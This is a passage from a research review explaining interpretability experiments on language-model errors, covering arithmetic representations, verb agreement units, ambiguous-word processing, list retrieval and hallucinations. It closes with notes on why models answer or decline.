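Zhou and colleagues proposed a different account, based on Fourier features. These are parts of the model's activity that rise and fall like waves as the number increases. A wave with a period of 2 separates even from odd numbers, and one with a period of 10 has the same height at 7, 17 and 27, so it indicates the last digit. Waves with periods in the hundreds change slowly and roughly indicate a number's size. In this account, the model combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with precise information about its last digit.

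Both accounts can produce the same mistake on the sum 132 + 238 = 370, although this example is derived from the accounts and is not an experimental result. If the model stores the digits 3, 7 and 0 and misreads the 7 as a 6, it answers 360. If it instead has the last digit right but estimates the size as 363, it also answers 360, the nearest number ending in 0. Any estimate between 355 and 365 would give 360, and any estimate between 365 and 375 would give the correct answer, so small errors in the estimate don't affect the answer, while larger ones make it wrong by a multiple of 10. If a wave with a period of 100 also fixes the last two digits, a bad estimate of size gives 270 or 470 instead.

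A model can also reach 360 in a third way, by not carrying the 1 when it adds the units digits, 2 and 8, to get 10. The tens column then gives 3 + 3 = 6.

The finding that 80% of errors affect a single digit doesn't help much to decide between the accounts either. An error of 10 changes the hundreds digit only when it crosses a multiple of 100. If all tens digits are equally common, nine in ten such errors will change just one digit, even in a model that doesn't store digits separately.

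The sums that do cross a boundary are more useful. For 132 + 268 = 400, misreading the tens digit by one place on its circle gives 410 or 490. Underestimating the total gives 390, as does missing a carry. An excess of answers like 490 would favour the account that numbers are stored as digits, and an excess of answers like 390 would count against it. Levy and Geva's error counts don't separate these sums from the rest.

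Zhou and colleagues took the same error pattern as evidence for Fourier features. The share of errors that were multiples of 10 was 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found the expected waves in the layer outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2. They couldn't examine the internals of the other three models, but hypothesized that these also use Fourier features because their errors were similar. Stored digits would produce the same errors, so the percentages aren't evidence for one account over the other.

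### Removing waves from GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues' better evidence comes from an intervention. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers of up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then filtered long waves (those with periods above roughly 10) or short waves (the rest) out of the attention layers, the MLP layers (the transformer's other main type of layer) or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

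| Layers filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The two single filters that hurt accuracy produced different errors. Without long waves in its MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100. Without short waves in its attention layers, its errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues had thus produced the multiples-of-10 error pattern on purpose, by damaging the part of the network they believed estimates size.

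Stored digits could explain the first set of errors, because filtering out everything with a period above 10 would also remove the tens and hundreds. The second set is harder to explain this way. A model that kept the tens and hundreds but chose the last digit at random would sometimes answer 370 instead of 378, and about two in nine of its wrong answers would miss by 6 or more, but no error in the second set was that large. These errors fit better with a model that falls back on an estimate of size, which would produce small errors in both directions.

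This is reasonable evidence that one fine-tuned model stores a number as its size plus its last digit. Concluding that GPT-4 does the same because it makes similar errors is the kind of weak inference from matching behaviour that Guest and Martin criticise.

### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a more specific shape to the number representations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. The shape combines a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call it a generalized helix because the line with just one circle would form a corkscrew.

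They tested the fit by patching. In GPT-J, replacing the activations for the first number with those from a donor run raised the logit of the donor's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore keeps most of the information the model needs for addition. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a standard statistical summary of the activations.

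Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that the model adds by rotating these circles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The evidence for this method is weaker, because they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the angles, and the helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1-8B less well than the other two models.

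Kantamneni and Tegmark used GPT-J's errors to rule out missed carries as the main cause of answers that were 10 too low. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. If missed carries caused the low answers, the units digits in those sums should nearly always have added up to 10 or more, but this was not significantly more common than in the model's other errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead point to the model's logits, which usually have their strongest peaks 10 apart. The numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer therefore get high scores too, and a general preference for smaller numbers makes the lower one the more common error.

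The helix and the digit code are similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. A circle for the units digit is the same as a circle with a period of 10. The two accounts differ slightly for the tens digit. A digit code puts 371 and 379 at the same point because both have a 7 in the tens place, while a smooth circle with a period of 100 puts them 29 degrees apart.

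Levy and Geva's edit can't detect that difference. On a circle with a period of 100, the number 375 is at position 75 and the opposite position is 25, so moving the number halfway round should again turn 375 into 325.

### Swapping the neurons for one digit

If the model computes each digit separately, changing how it computes one digit should not affect the others. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested this prediction on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2 7B, all of which can output a three-digit answer as one token. They found the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished the calculations in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on a different problem. For example, if the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578 and its units neurons are given their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, only the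 units digit should change, giving 573.

| Model, addition | Units changed alone | Tens changed alone | Hundreds changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are much higher than Levy and Geva's, and they come from actual additions. The separation isn't complete, however. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of an answer with both the donor's units and its tens by 11 points. The three groups were also large, together containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average. Baeumel and colleagues chose the cut-off for membership that worked best for each digit.

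If the model stored an estimate of size plus a last digit, we would usually expect the same outcome for the units. After the swap, the model would output a number near 578 that ends in the donor's last digit. If that digit is 6, both accounts predict 576. The two accounts agree for 60 of the 90 possible pairs of different last digits, the pairs whose digits differ by less than 5.

The most informative experiment, by Baeumel and colleagues, tested how the model carries. They ran 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units neurons the values they had in 347 + 415 = 762, a sum with a carry. An answer of 572 would mean that only the units digit had changed, and 582 would mean that the carry had transferred too. In Llama 3 8B, the probability of answers like 572 rose far more than that of answers like 582, so they concluded that other parts of the model handle carrying.

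The same result, a strong preference for answers like 572, is also evidence that Llama 3 8B stores digits separately. An account based on size favours 582 in this example, because it is the nearest number to 578 that ends in 2. If the digits in such problems are evenly distributed, that account favours the higher answer about as often as the lower one, whereas an account based on separate digits always favours the lower one. However, Baeumel and colleagues pooled their 200 pairs without sorting them by distance.

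### What the 2026 studies add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the Fourier account in Llama 3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model in Baeumel and colleagues' carrying experiment. Their paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identifies 28 MLP neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

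The periods of 20 and 50 fit poorly with a pure digit code. A number's position in a cycle of 20 depends on its last digit and on whether its tens digit is odd or even, so neurons with that period mix two digits. But a few mixed neurons don't rule out the model processing digits separately elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues had to multiply their edits by 10 to steer the model with these waves, which they take as a sign that the waves may not fully control what later layers do.

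One of Feucht and colleagues' patches produced a digit error. The model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and converting 14 to February. When they patched this intermediate sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the model became more likely to answer 14, as expected, but also 114. They suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months. It would be hard to distinguish 14 from 114 if the patched sum lacked either a hundreds digit or a wave with a long period.

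The best account may also vary between models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, searched for the directions in a model's activity that control its answers to arithmetic problems, and measured how much of that control came from the directions most closely aligned with the waves. In Llama 3.1-8B, the 11 most closely aligned directions out of 16 recovered 84% of the effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 most closely aligned out of 22 recovered only 23%, the other 11 recovered 7%, and the full effect required both sets. Steering with the waves alone produced the intended number 52% of the time in Llama, but only about 5% of the time, near chance, in Gemma.

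Juan and colleagues also divided Gemma's 22 directions into those that select the digit it is about to write and those with little immediate effect. When they took the first group from a run with the answer 52 and the second from a run with the answer 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of cases. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so it had already written the 5 before it selected the 7, and this result can make the digits look separately stored even if they are not. The second group also carried enough information to identify the whole number among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time.

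Waves in a model's number representations are weaker evidence than they once seemed that the model has learned remainders. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who include all four researchers behind the 2024 Fourier paper, found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet probes couldn't read the last digit from its number representations at better than chance. Fu and colleagues therefore consider such peaks an unreliable sign that a model has learned remainders. This weakens the case for Fourier features in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not the filtering results in GPT-2-XL.

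Recent papers again point to carrying as an explanation for errors on longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that two kinds of mistake together made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One kind comes from shifting a number into the wrong columns. The other is the close-carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, as in the third route to 360. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication, describes a possible cause, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that probes could read a continuous carry signal in Qwen3-4B, although this doesn't show that the signal causes the errors. GPT-J's errors on two-digit sums and these models' errors on long ones could easily have different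 causes, even when both are multiples of 10.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

The best test would repeat the units swap on problems chosen so that the accounts disagree. The model should output the whole answer as one token, as Llama 3 8B does, so that it can't commit to the tens digit first. Neither sum should involve a carry, because a copied carry could also move the answer up by 10. With 347 + 232 = 579 as the base, the predictions are:

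| Donor's last digit | Separate digits | Size plus last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 577 | 577 |
| 4 | 574 | 574 or 584 |
| 2 | 572 | 582 |
| 0 | 570 | 580 |

A donor such as 260 + 510 = 770 would supply the 0. The first row is a control, since a swap that fails to produce 577 hasn't transferred the last digit and can't test either account. The last row is the most informative, because 580 is 1 away from the base answer and 570 is 9 away, so even a fairly rough estimate of size should favour 580.

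The experimenter should run the test twice on the same model, once choosing neurons by digit, as Baeumel and colleagues did, and once by period, as Feucht and colleagues did. If both versions give 570, the model keeps its tens digit separate from its last digit, whatever waves appear in its activity. If both give 580, the model is using an estimate of size to select its answer. If the results differ, the model probably holds the number in more than one form, which would also help explain why Levy and Geva had to multiply their edit by 19.

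## Grammar, context and retrieval errors tested by ablation and patching

Interventions have ruled out some candidate mechanisms for arithmetic, but more than one remains. They have given more decisive results for three other kinds of error: verbs that agree with the wrong noun, ambiguous words read in the wrong sense, and items retrieved from the wrong place in a list.

### Verbs that agree with the wrong noun

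In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", but language models sometimes give a higher probability to "greets" because "car" is singular. People make this mistake too. Researchers measure how often a model makes it by giving the model the start of the sentence and checking which form of the verb is more probable, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

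These errors suggested that networks rely on shallow rules about word order rather than grammar, such as making the verb agree with the most recent noun or with the first noun in the sentence. Accuracy alone rules out a network that always uses the most recent noun, because it would get every sentence like this one wrong. Both the first-noun rule and real grammatical processing would get them all right, and a network using either could still make occasional errors if the nearby noun interfered.

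Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network that reads one word at a time. Theirs had 1,300 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested the network again. Only two units, when set to zero, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences. Unit 776 mattered when the subject was plural, and unit 988 when it was singular.

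| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car kindly" | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
| "The boy near the cars kindly" | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
| Sentences from ordinary text | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

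("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.)

An LSTM unit can hold a number across several words because two gates, with values between 0 and 1, control what it stores:

$$\text{new value} = \text{forget gate} \times \text{old value} + \text{input gate} \times \text{candidate value}$$

Unit 988 stores "singular" as a negative number. In a simplified example with invented values, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate value is −0.9 at the word "boy", so the unit stores −0.9. At "cars", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the new value is 1 × (−0.9) = −0.9, and the plural noun doesn't change it. The recorded gates behaved much like this, although the input gate didn't close completely on the word right after the subject.

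Another unit, 1150, helps control the gates. Its activity stays high from a subject to the matching verb and then drops sharply, even when another verb comes in between. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units open and their input gates shut. This is good evidence against the idea that the network uses only word order. In a later study of an Italian network, the main number unit returned to baseline after the first verb of a sentence like "the son says that the boy loves" and then stored the number of the second subject, which a unit that simply held the first noun's number wouldn't do.

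The shallow account was partly right, however. Lakretz and colleagues also found ten short-range units that track the number of the most recent noun, and the network uses them when the subject and verb are close together. The two long-range units nearly always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb form. The errors may therefore come from interference by the short-range units, a possibility the team left for future work. If so, the errors did reveal a shallow mechanism, but not the more sophisticated one responsible for most of the network's success.

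### Predicting errors from the number units

If so few units carry number over long distances, the network should have trouble with two subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* with Italian sentences like "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The number units hold the number of "boy" until "knows", so they can't also carry the number of "farmer" past "fathers" to "watches". The network should therefore fail on the inner verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. Without "near the fathers", the short-range units might be enough to get the inner verb right.

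They first checked that Italian-language networks have similar units. In one network, removing a single unit reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb. Across 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy on these sentences to chance. Removing several more reduced it to about 10%, because the networks defaulted to the singular verb.

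The prediction was correct. The network did better than chance on the outer verb, but when the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the outer subject's number. This supports the proposed mechanism more than chance performance would have, since a network that had only lost the inner subject's number would be expected to be wrong about half the time. The network made almost no errors on "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", which has just as many nouns but lets the units finish with one subject before they store the next.

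Other theories also predict trouble with nested sentences. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) reviews several from psychology. One, dependency locality theory, scores the difficulty of linking each verb to its nouns by counting the new nouns and verbs that the link spans. In "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", the score is 3 at "bit", 7 at "chased" and 5 at "ran", so an inner verb is again the hardest. Another attributes the difficulty to how rare such sentences are. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested 61 Italian speakers, who also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, although they stayed slightly above chance. The extra difficulty of inner verbs is therefore weak evidence for number units in particular, and the ablations and recorded activity are much better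 evidence.

Transformers make a similar mistake, although they lack an LSTM's gates. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences. When the inner verb came straight after its subject, as in "the keys that the man holds", the models rarely chose the wrong verb form. Adding three words between the inner subject and its verb, such as "near the cabinets", pushed accuracy below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural.

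GPT-2's errors don't fully match the LSTM's, though. An English LSTM in the same experiment also fell below chance in the reverse case, where the inner subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular. A network that reuses the outer subject's number should fail in both cases, but GPT-2 fell below chance only when the inner subject was singular. All the models made more errors when the correct verb was singular, so a preference for plural verbs may account for part of GPT-2's failure. The researchers noted that the mechanism in transformers was poorly understood.

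A later experiment makes a fixed storage limit an unlikely explanation for at least one transformer. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Given only the start of each sentence, it did worse than chance in two of the difficult conditions. When eight grammatical sentences came first, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to keep track of both subjects. (The human volunteers had also had help, in the form of 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer.)

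### Words read in the wrong sense

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) studied errors such as answering as if a bank were a financial institution when the prompt had already mentioned a fishing rod. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B.

They asked two questions about each prompt, one whose correct answer was "yes" (is the bank a geographical feature?) and one whose correct answer was "no" (is it a financial institution?), and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that always answered "yes" would get half the individual questions right but none of the pairs. A model that answered at random would get 25% of the pairs right.

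The model did very well on the plain prompts, but its accuracy fell sharply when the team added up to five random Wikipedia sentences before or after the clue (here, the fishing rod). Accuracy also fell in two other tests, one with prompts that gave a new name for a country's capital and one with prompts that gave the gender of someone in a particular profession.

At least three explanations fit this drop:

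- The extra sentences stop the model from ever working out which kind of bank is meant.
- The model works it out, but too late to affect the answer.
- The model works it out in time, but something else interferes with the answer.

Lepori and colleagues proposed the second explanation, which they call a race condition. A transformer processes all the words of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer. At each layer, the model can process the words of the question using only what earlier layers have computed about "bank". Suppose the model stops using information from "bank" to process the question after layer 20, but doesn't compute the river sense of "bank" until layer 24. The river sense is then computed too late to affect the answer.

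#### When the question stops reading

Lepori and colleagues used attention ablation to find in which layers the context matters. Attention lets one token take in information from others. They set all attention to the clue to zero in five neighbouring layers at a time, and rescaled the remaining attention to make up the difference. Doing this in the early layers lowered accuracy. Blocking attention to the distracting sentences in those layers raised it. Neither change had much effect in the second half of the network.

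The model's answer also becomes detectable about halfway through its layers. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to activations at each layer, on the last token. From around layer 20, the scores for "yes" and "no" began to differ between questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong.

These results are evidence for a deadline, but they don't show that "bank" is processed too late to meet it. Blocking the clue cut it off from every other token, including those in the question, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the information has to pass through "bank".

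To see which sense of "bank" and similar words the model represented at each layer, the researchers copied the words' activations into a prompt that asked the model to describe an unnamed thing. For "bow" meaning a ribbon, the model described a weapon when the activations came from layer 6 and a decorative knot when they came from layer 8. When the prompt included distracting sentences, the right sense tended to appear at a later layer. The right sense was also less likely to appear at all for questions that the model got wrong. Some of these failures therefore fit the first explanation better than the second.

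#### Moving a word to an earlier layer

The patching experiments changed only the model's representation of the word in question. In cross-patching, Lepori and colleagues copied the representation of "bank" from a run without distracting sentences (the donor) into the same layer of a run with them (the base), and accuracy rose. This suggests that a poor representation of "bank" caused many of the errors. But the copied representation came from a different prompt, so cross-patching can't show whether the base run would have produced a good one at a later layer.

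Backpatching tests this by copying a representation from a later layer into an earlier layer for the same input. If the representation of "bank" carries the river sense at layer 24, the experimenter can copy it into layer 6, before the model has finished processing the question. For the ambiguous words, the researchers chose prompts on which the model got 50% of the pairs right, and backpatching raised that score by more than 30 percentage points.

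However, backpatching also gives the model extra computation. The copy from layer 24 enters at layer 6 and goes through the layers in between a second time, which alone might improve it. In the frozen version, the experimenters put the same copy into every layer from 6 to 24 so that nothing could process it further, and accuracy rose by a similar amount. For most combinations of layers, then, the benefit comes from having the word ready earlier. Extra processing seemed to help when the copy went into layer 2 or 4, where the frozen version did worse.

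#### Counting any successful patch

Lepori and colleagues counted a question pair as repaired if any combination of layers made both answers right. This is a generous rule. If each combination had an independent 2% chance of repairing a pair by luck, trying 50 combinations would repair about 64% of the failures.

As a noise baseline, to check whether the gains came from making many attempts, the researchers added small random changes to the word's activations about 200 times for each pair and again counted any success. Accuracy rose only slightly, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain the large gains from backpatching. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the activations, and replacing a word's activations with those from a much later layer is probably a far bigger change. Copying in a different word's activations from a late layer would have been a closer comparison.

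The design of the question pairs is a better defence. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "bank" can't depend on a question that comes afterwards, and the patch is the same for both questions. A patch that only pushed the model towards "yes" would push it towards the wrong answer when the correct answer is "no". To get both answers right, the patch has to change the meaning the model assigns to the word, or at least how the model uses that meaning.

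The generous rule casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Many single combinations of layers gave modest improvements on the ambiguous words, but none came close to the gain of more than 30 points. Choosing the layers in advance would therefore give much less benefit, and the researchers say that the method isn't practical as a repair. They suggest that different questions need different layers, which is plausible if some words acquire their meaning in later layers than others. But choosing the layers after seeing the answers also makes it more likely that some of the gain is due to chance.

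The experiments are good evidence that many failing runs contain a usable version of the word at a later layer, which is inconsistent with the first explanation. They are weaker evidence that lateness caused every error a patch could repair. Similar results in Llama-2-13B and a smaller Gemma model make it unlikely that the effect is specific to one network.

### Items retrieved from the wrong place in a list

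Language models can also mismatch details in a prompt. Given a list of people and the foods they love, a model asked about one person may name a food that someone else loves. Models often do worst with information in the middle of a long prompt, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

Earlier studies concluded that models find linked items by position. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model would identify Tim's clause as the fourth and retrieve the food from the fourth clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compared this with two alternatives. A lexical mechanism finds the clause that contains the name "Tim". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer, "tea".

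All three mechanisms give the correct answer when they work, so right answers can't distinguish them. Ordinary patching may not either. Suppose the base prompt lists four people with the food or drink that each one loves (Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea), then asks about Tim. If the donor prompt had the same list and asked about Ann, a patch could carry over "first clause", "Ann" or a pointer to "ale". All of these lead to "ale" in the base prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the donor's list as well:

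| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Donor | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

They copied the activations of the donor's last token into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism now predicts a different food:

| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer in the base run |
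|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Patch has no effect | nothing that matters | tea |

Because "pie" is also the donor prompt's answer, the patch might have copied the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. The researchers replaced "pie" in the donor prompt with "cod", which doesn't appear in the base prompt. The model should then output "cod" if the patch copies a finished answer, but not if it copies a pointer, because the base prompt has no "cod" to point to. The model didn't output "cod" when they patched the layer they had chosen, but it did when they patched one layer later. The model can therefore output a food that isn't in its prompt, but at the earlier layer it has only a pointer.

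A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism because it processes text from left to right. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in its clause. The model's activations at "Tim" therefore can't contain information about "tea", so searching for a name labelled "tea" would fail. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last.

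#### Position in the middle of a list

With 20 groups of linked items, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, the small model studied most closely. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive prediction. Most answers that matched none of the three predictions came from groups near the one that position pointed to, so the model's positional information seems to be only approximate in the middle of the list.

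Earlier studies unsurprisingly found strong evidence for retrieval by position in lists of two or three groups, since such lists have almost no middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20, position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group list changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of words.

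They then built a simple model of the language model's choices. It gives each group *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional group, and its width *σ* depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a weight, which also depends on the place in the list, to the score of a single group. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the three mechanisms point to groups 10, 4 and 15, the scores have a broad hump around 10 and sharp spikes at 4 and 15.

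The researchers fitted this model on some combinations of the three positions and tested it on others. The table shows how closely its predicted probabilities matched those of Gemma-2-2B, where 1 is a perfect match. Each group in this task had three items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

| Version of the model | Answer is first item | Answer is second item | Answer is third item |
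|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, rough position | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three mechanisms, exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Rough position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper emphasises the contrast between 95% agreement for the full model and 44% for exact position alone, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely. This comparison slightly understates how well position can do alone, because approximate position scores between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other two mechanisms. Adding them still improves the match considerably, but much of the older view's failure comes from assuming that the model represents position exactly.

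The 95% figure also applies to only two of the nine models tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the patching experiment on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all nine relied on position mainly at the ends of the list. They report the fitted model's agreement only for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it ranged from 0.92 to 0.96.

The 20% figure measures how often the model follows position when the three mechanisms disagree. In an unaltered prompt they all point to the same group, so the figure doesn't show how much the model relies on position in ordinary retrieval. The dispute over cats with elephant skin raised the same problem. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently chose the group they both pointed to. When they removed the target of the lexical or reflexive mechanism, the model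 fell back on position and often chose a neighbouring group. Positional information is therefore available in the middle of the list, but it is too imprecise to identify the right group on its own.

The conclusion is clearer here than for the misread words, because each candidate mechanism would produce a different answer under the same patch. The older view was right about one of the mechanisms, but it was a mistake to generalise from short lists.

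### Two explanations for failures in longer prompts

Both the race between layers and the mixture of retrieval mechanisms predict that a model will make more errors as its prompt gets longer. In the race, extra sentences delay the processing of a word's meaning until layers where the question's tokens no longer take information from that word. In the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that filler text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional mechanism less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional mechanism was nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models have trouble using information from the middle of a long prompt.

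Where the information appears in the prompt doesn't easily separate the two accounts either. Lepori and colleagues found that, in prompts of only 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy depended on where the clue was among five distracting sentences. In Llama-2, accuracy was reliably lowest when the clue was in the middle.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how closely the two accounts could agree. Suppose a model has to find Tim's food in a list of 20, with increasing amounts of filler. In the race version, the link between "Tim" and "tea" forms on average at layer 12 with no filler, layer 16 with some and layer 20 with a lot, with a standard deviation of 4 layers. The model answers correctly only if the link forms by layer 20. In the position version, the model estimates Tim's place in the list and takes the food from the nearest group. The standard deviation of its estimate is 0.22 places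 with no filler, 0.36 with some and 0.74 with a lot.

| Filler | Accuracy, late link | Accuracy, rough position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Some | 84% | 84% |
| A lot | 50% | 50% |

More accuracy measurements at these three lengths would not distinguish the two versions, but examining the wrong answers might. With a lot of filler, about nine in ten errors in the position version come from a group next to Tim's. If the model in the race version guesses among the other 19 foods whenever the link is late, only about one in ten of its errors will come from those neighbouring groups.

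But under the race version, the model could also fall back on a rough position when the link forms late, and most of its errors would then come from neighbours too. Backpatching could distinguish the two accounts. If the link forms too late, copying "tea" from a later layer into an earlier one should correct the answer. If the only problem is a poor estimate of Tim's place, and "tea" carries no better information at later layers, the copy should make little difference. Both teams tested Gemma-2-2B, so it would be a natural model for this test. The two accounts may also be compatible. The lexical mechanism could weaken in long prompts because its links form too late for the question to use them.

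## Case reports of failures in deployed models

In the experiments on context errors, researchers wrote prompts for which rival explanations predicted different answers. When a model fails in ordinary use or during a safety test, nobody has designed the input to do this, and people outside the company often can't inspect the model's activations. Investigators have to infer the cause from what the model did.

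### Two causes of false answers

Mistral-7B, a small open model, once answered that the Java Trench is in the Pacific Ocean, when it is in the Indian Ocean. The model might never have learned this, or it might have learned it and still given the wrong answer. The wrong answer would look the same in both cases. But a model that lacks the fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer, while one that has learned it may only need a different prompt.

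Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two cases by sampling six answers to each trivia question from three open models. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right, as with Mistral's answers about the Java Trench, and as missing if none were. They excluded facts with mixed results.

A model sometimes gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly when the text around them changed. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise, with one example, led to wrong answers on 4–12% of these questions, including one about the Java Trench. Putting three wrong answers to other questions in the prompt raised the range to 11–24%.

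A further instruction, to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text", corrected between 9 and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1 to 3% of the errors on missing facts. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were sorted. The model had already answered every "known" question correctly under another prompt, so changing the prompt again could be expected to bring back the right answer sometimes. Six right answers also don't show that a fact is secure. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right each time would give six right answers 26% of the time, so some "known" facts may be weakly held ones that the model could get wrong after almost any change of wording.

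Simhi and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on missing facts. The probes were right about 50% of the time with the milder prompts and 60 to 70% of the time when the prompts included wrong answers, compared with 33% for guessing. So the activations differ somewhat between the two kinds of error, but the probes don't show what caused either.

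#### Why a model answers when it lacks the fact

A model that lacks a fact could decline to answer. In 2025 researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does so. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Features for the model's role as an assistant activated features for being unable to answer, so the model declined by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activated other features that suppressed this default, and the model answered.

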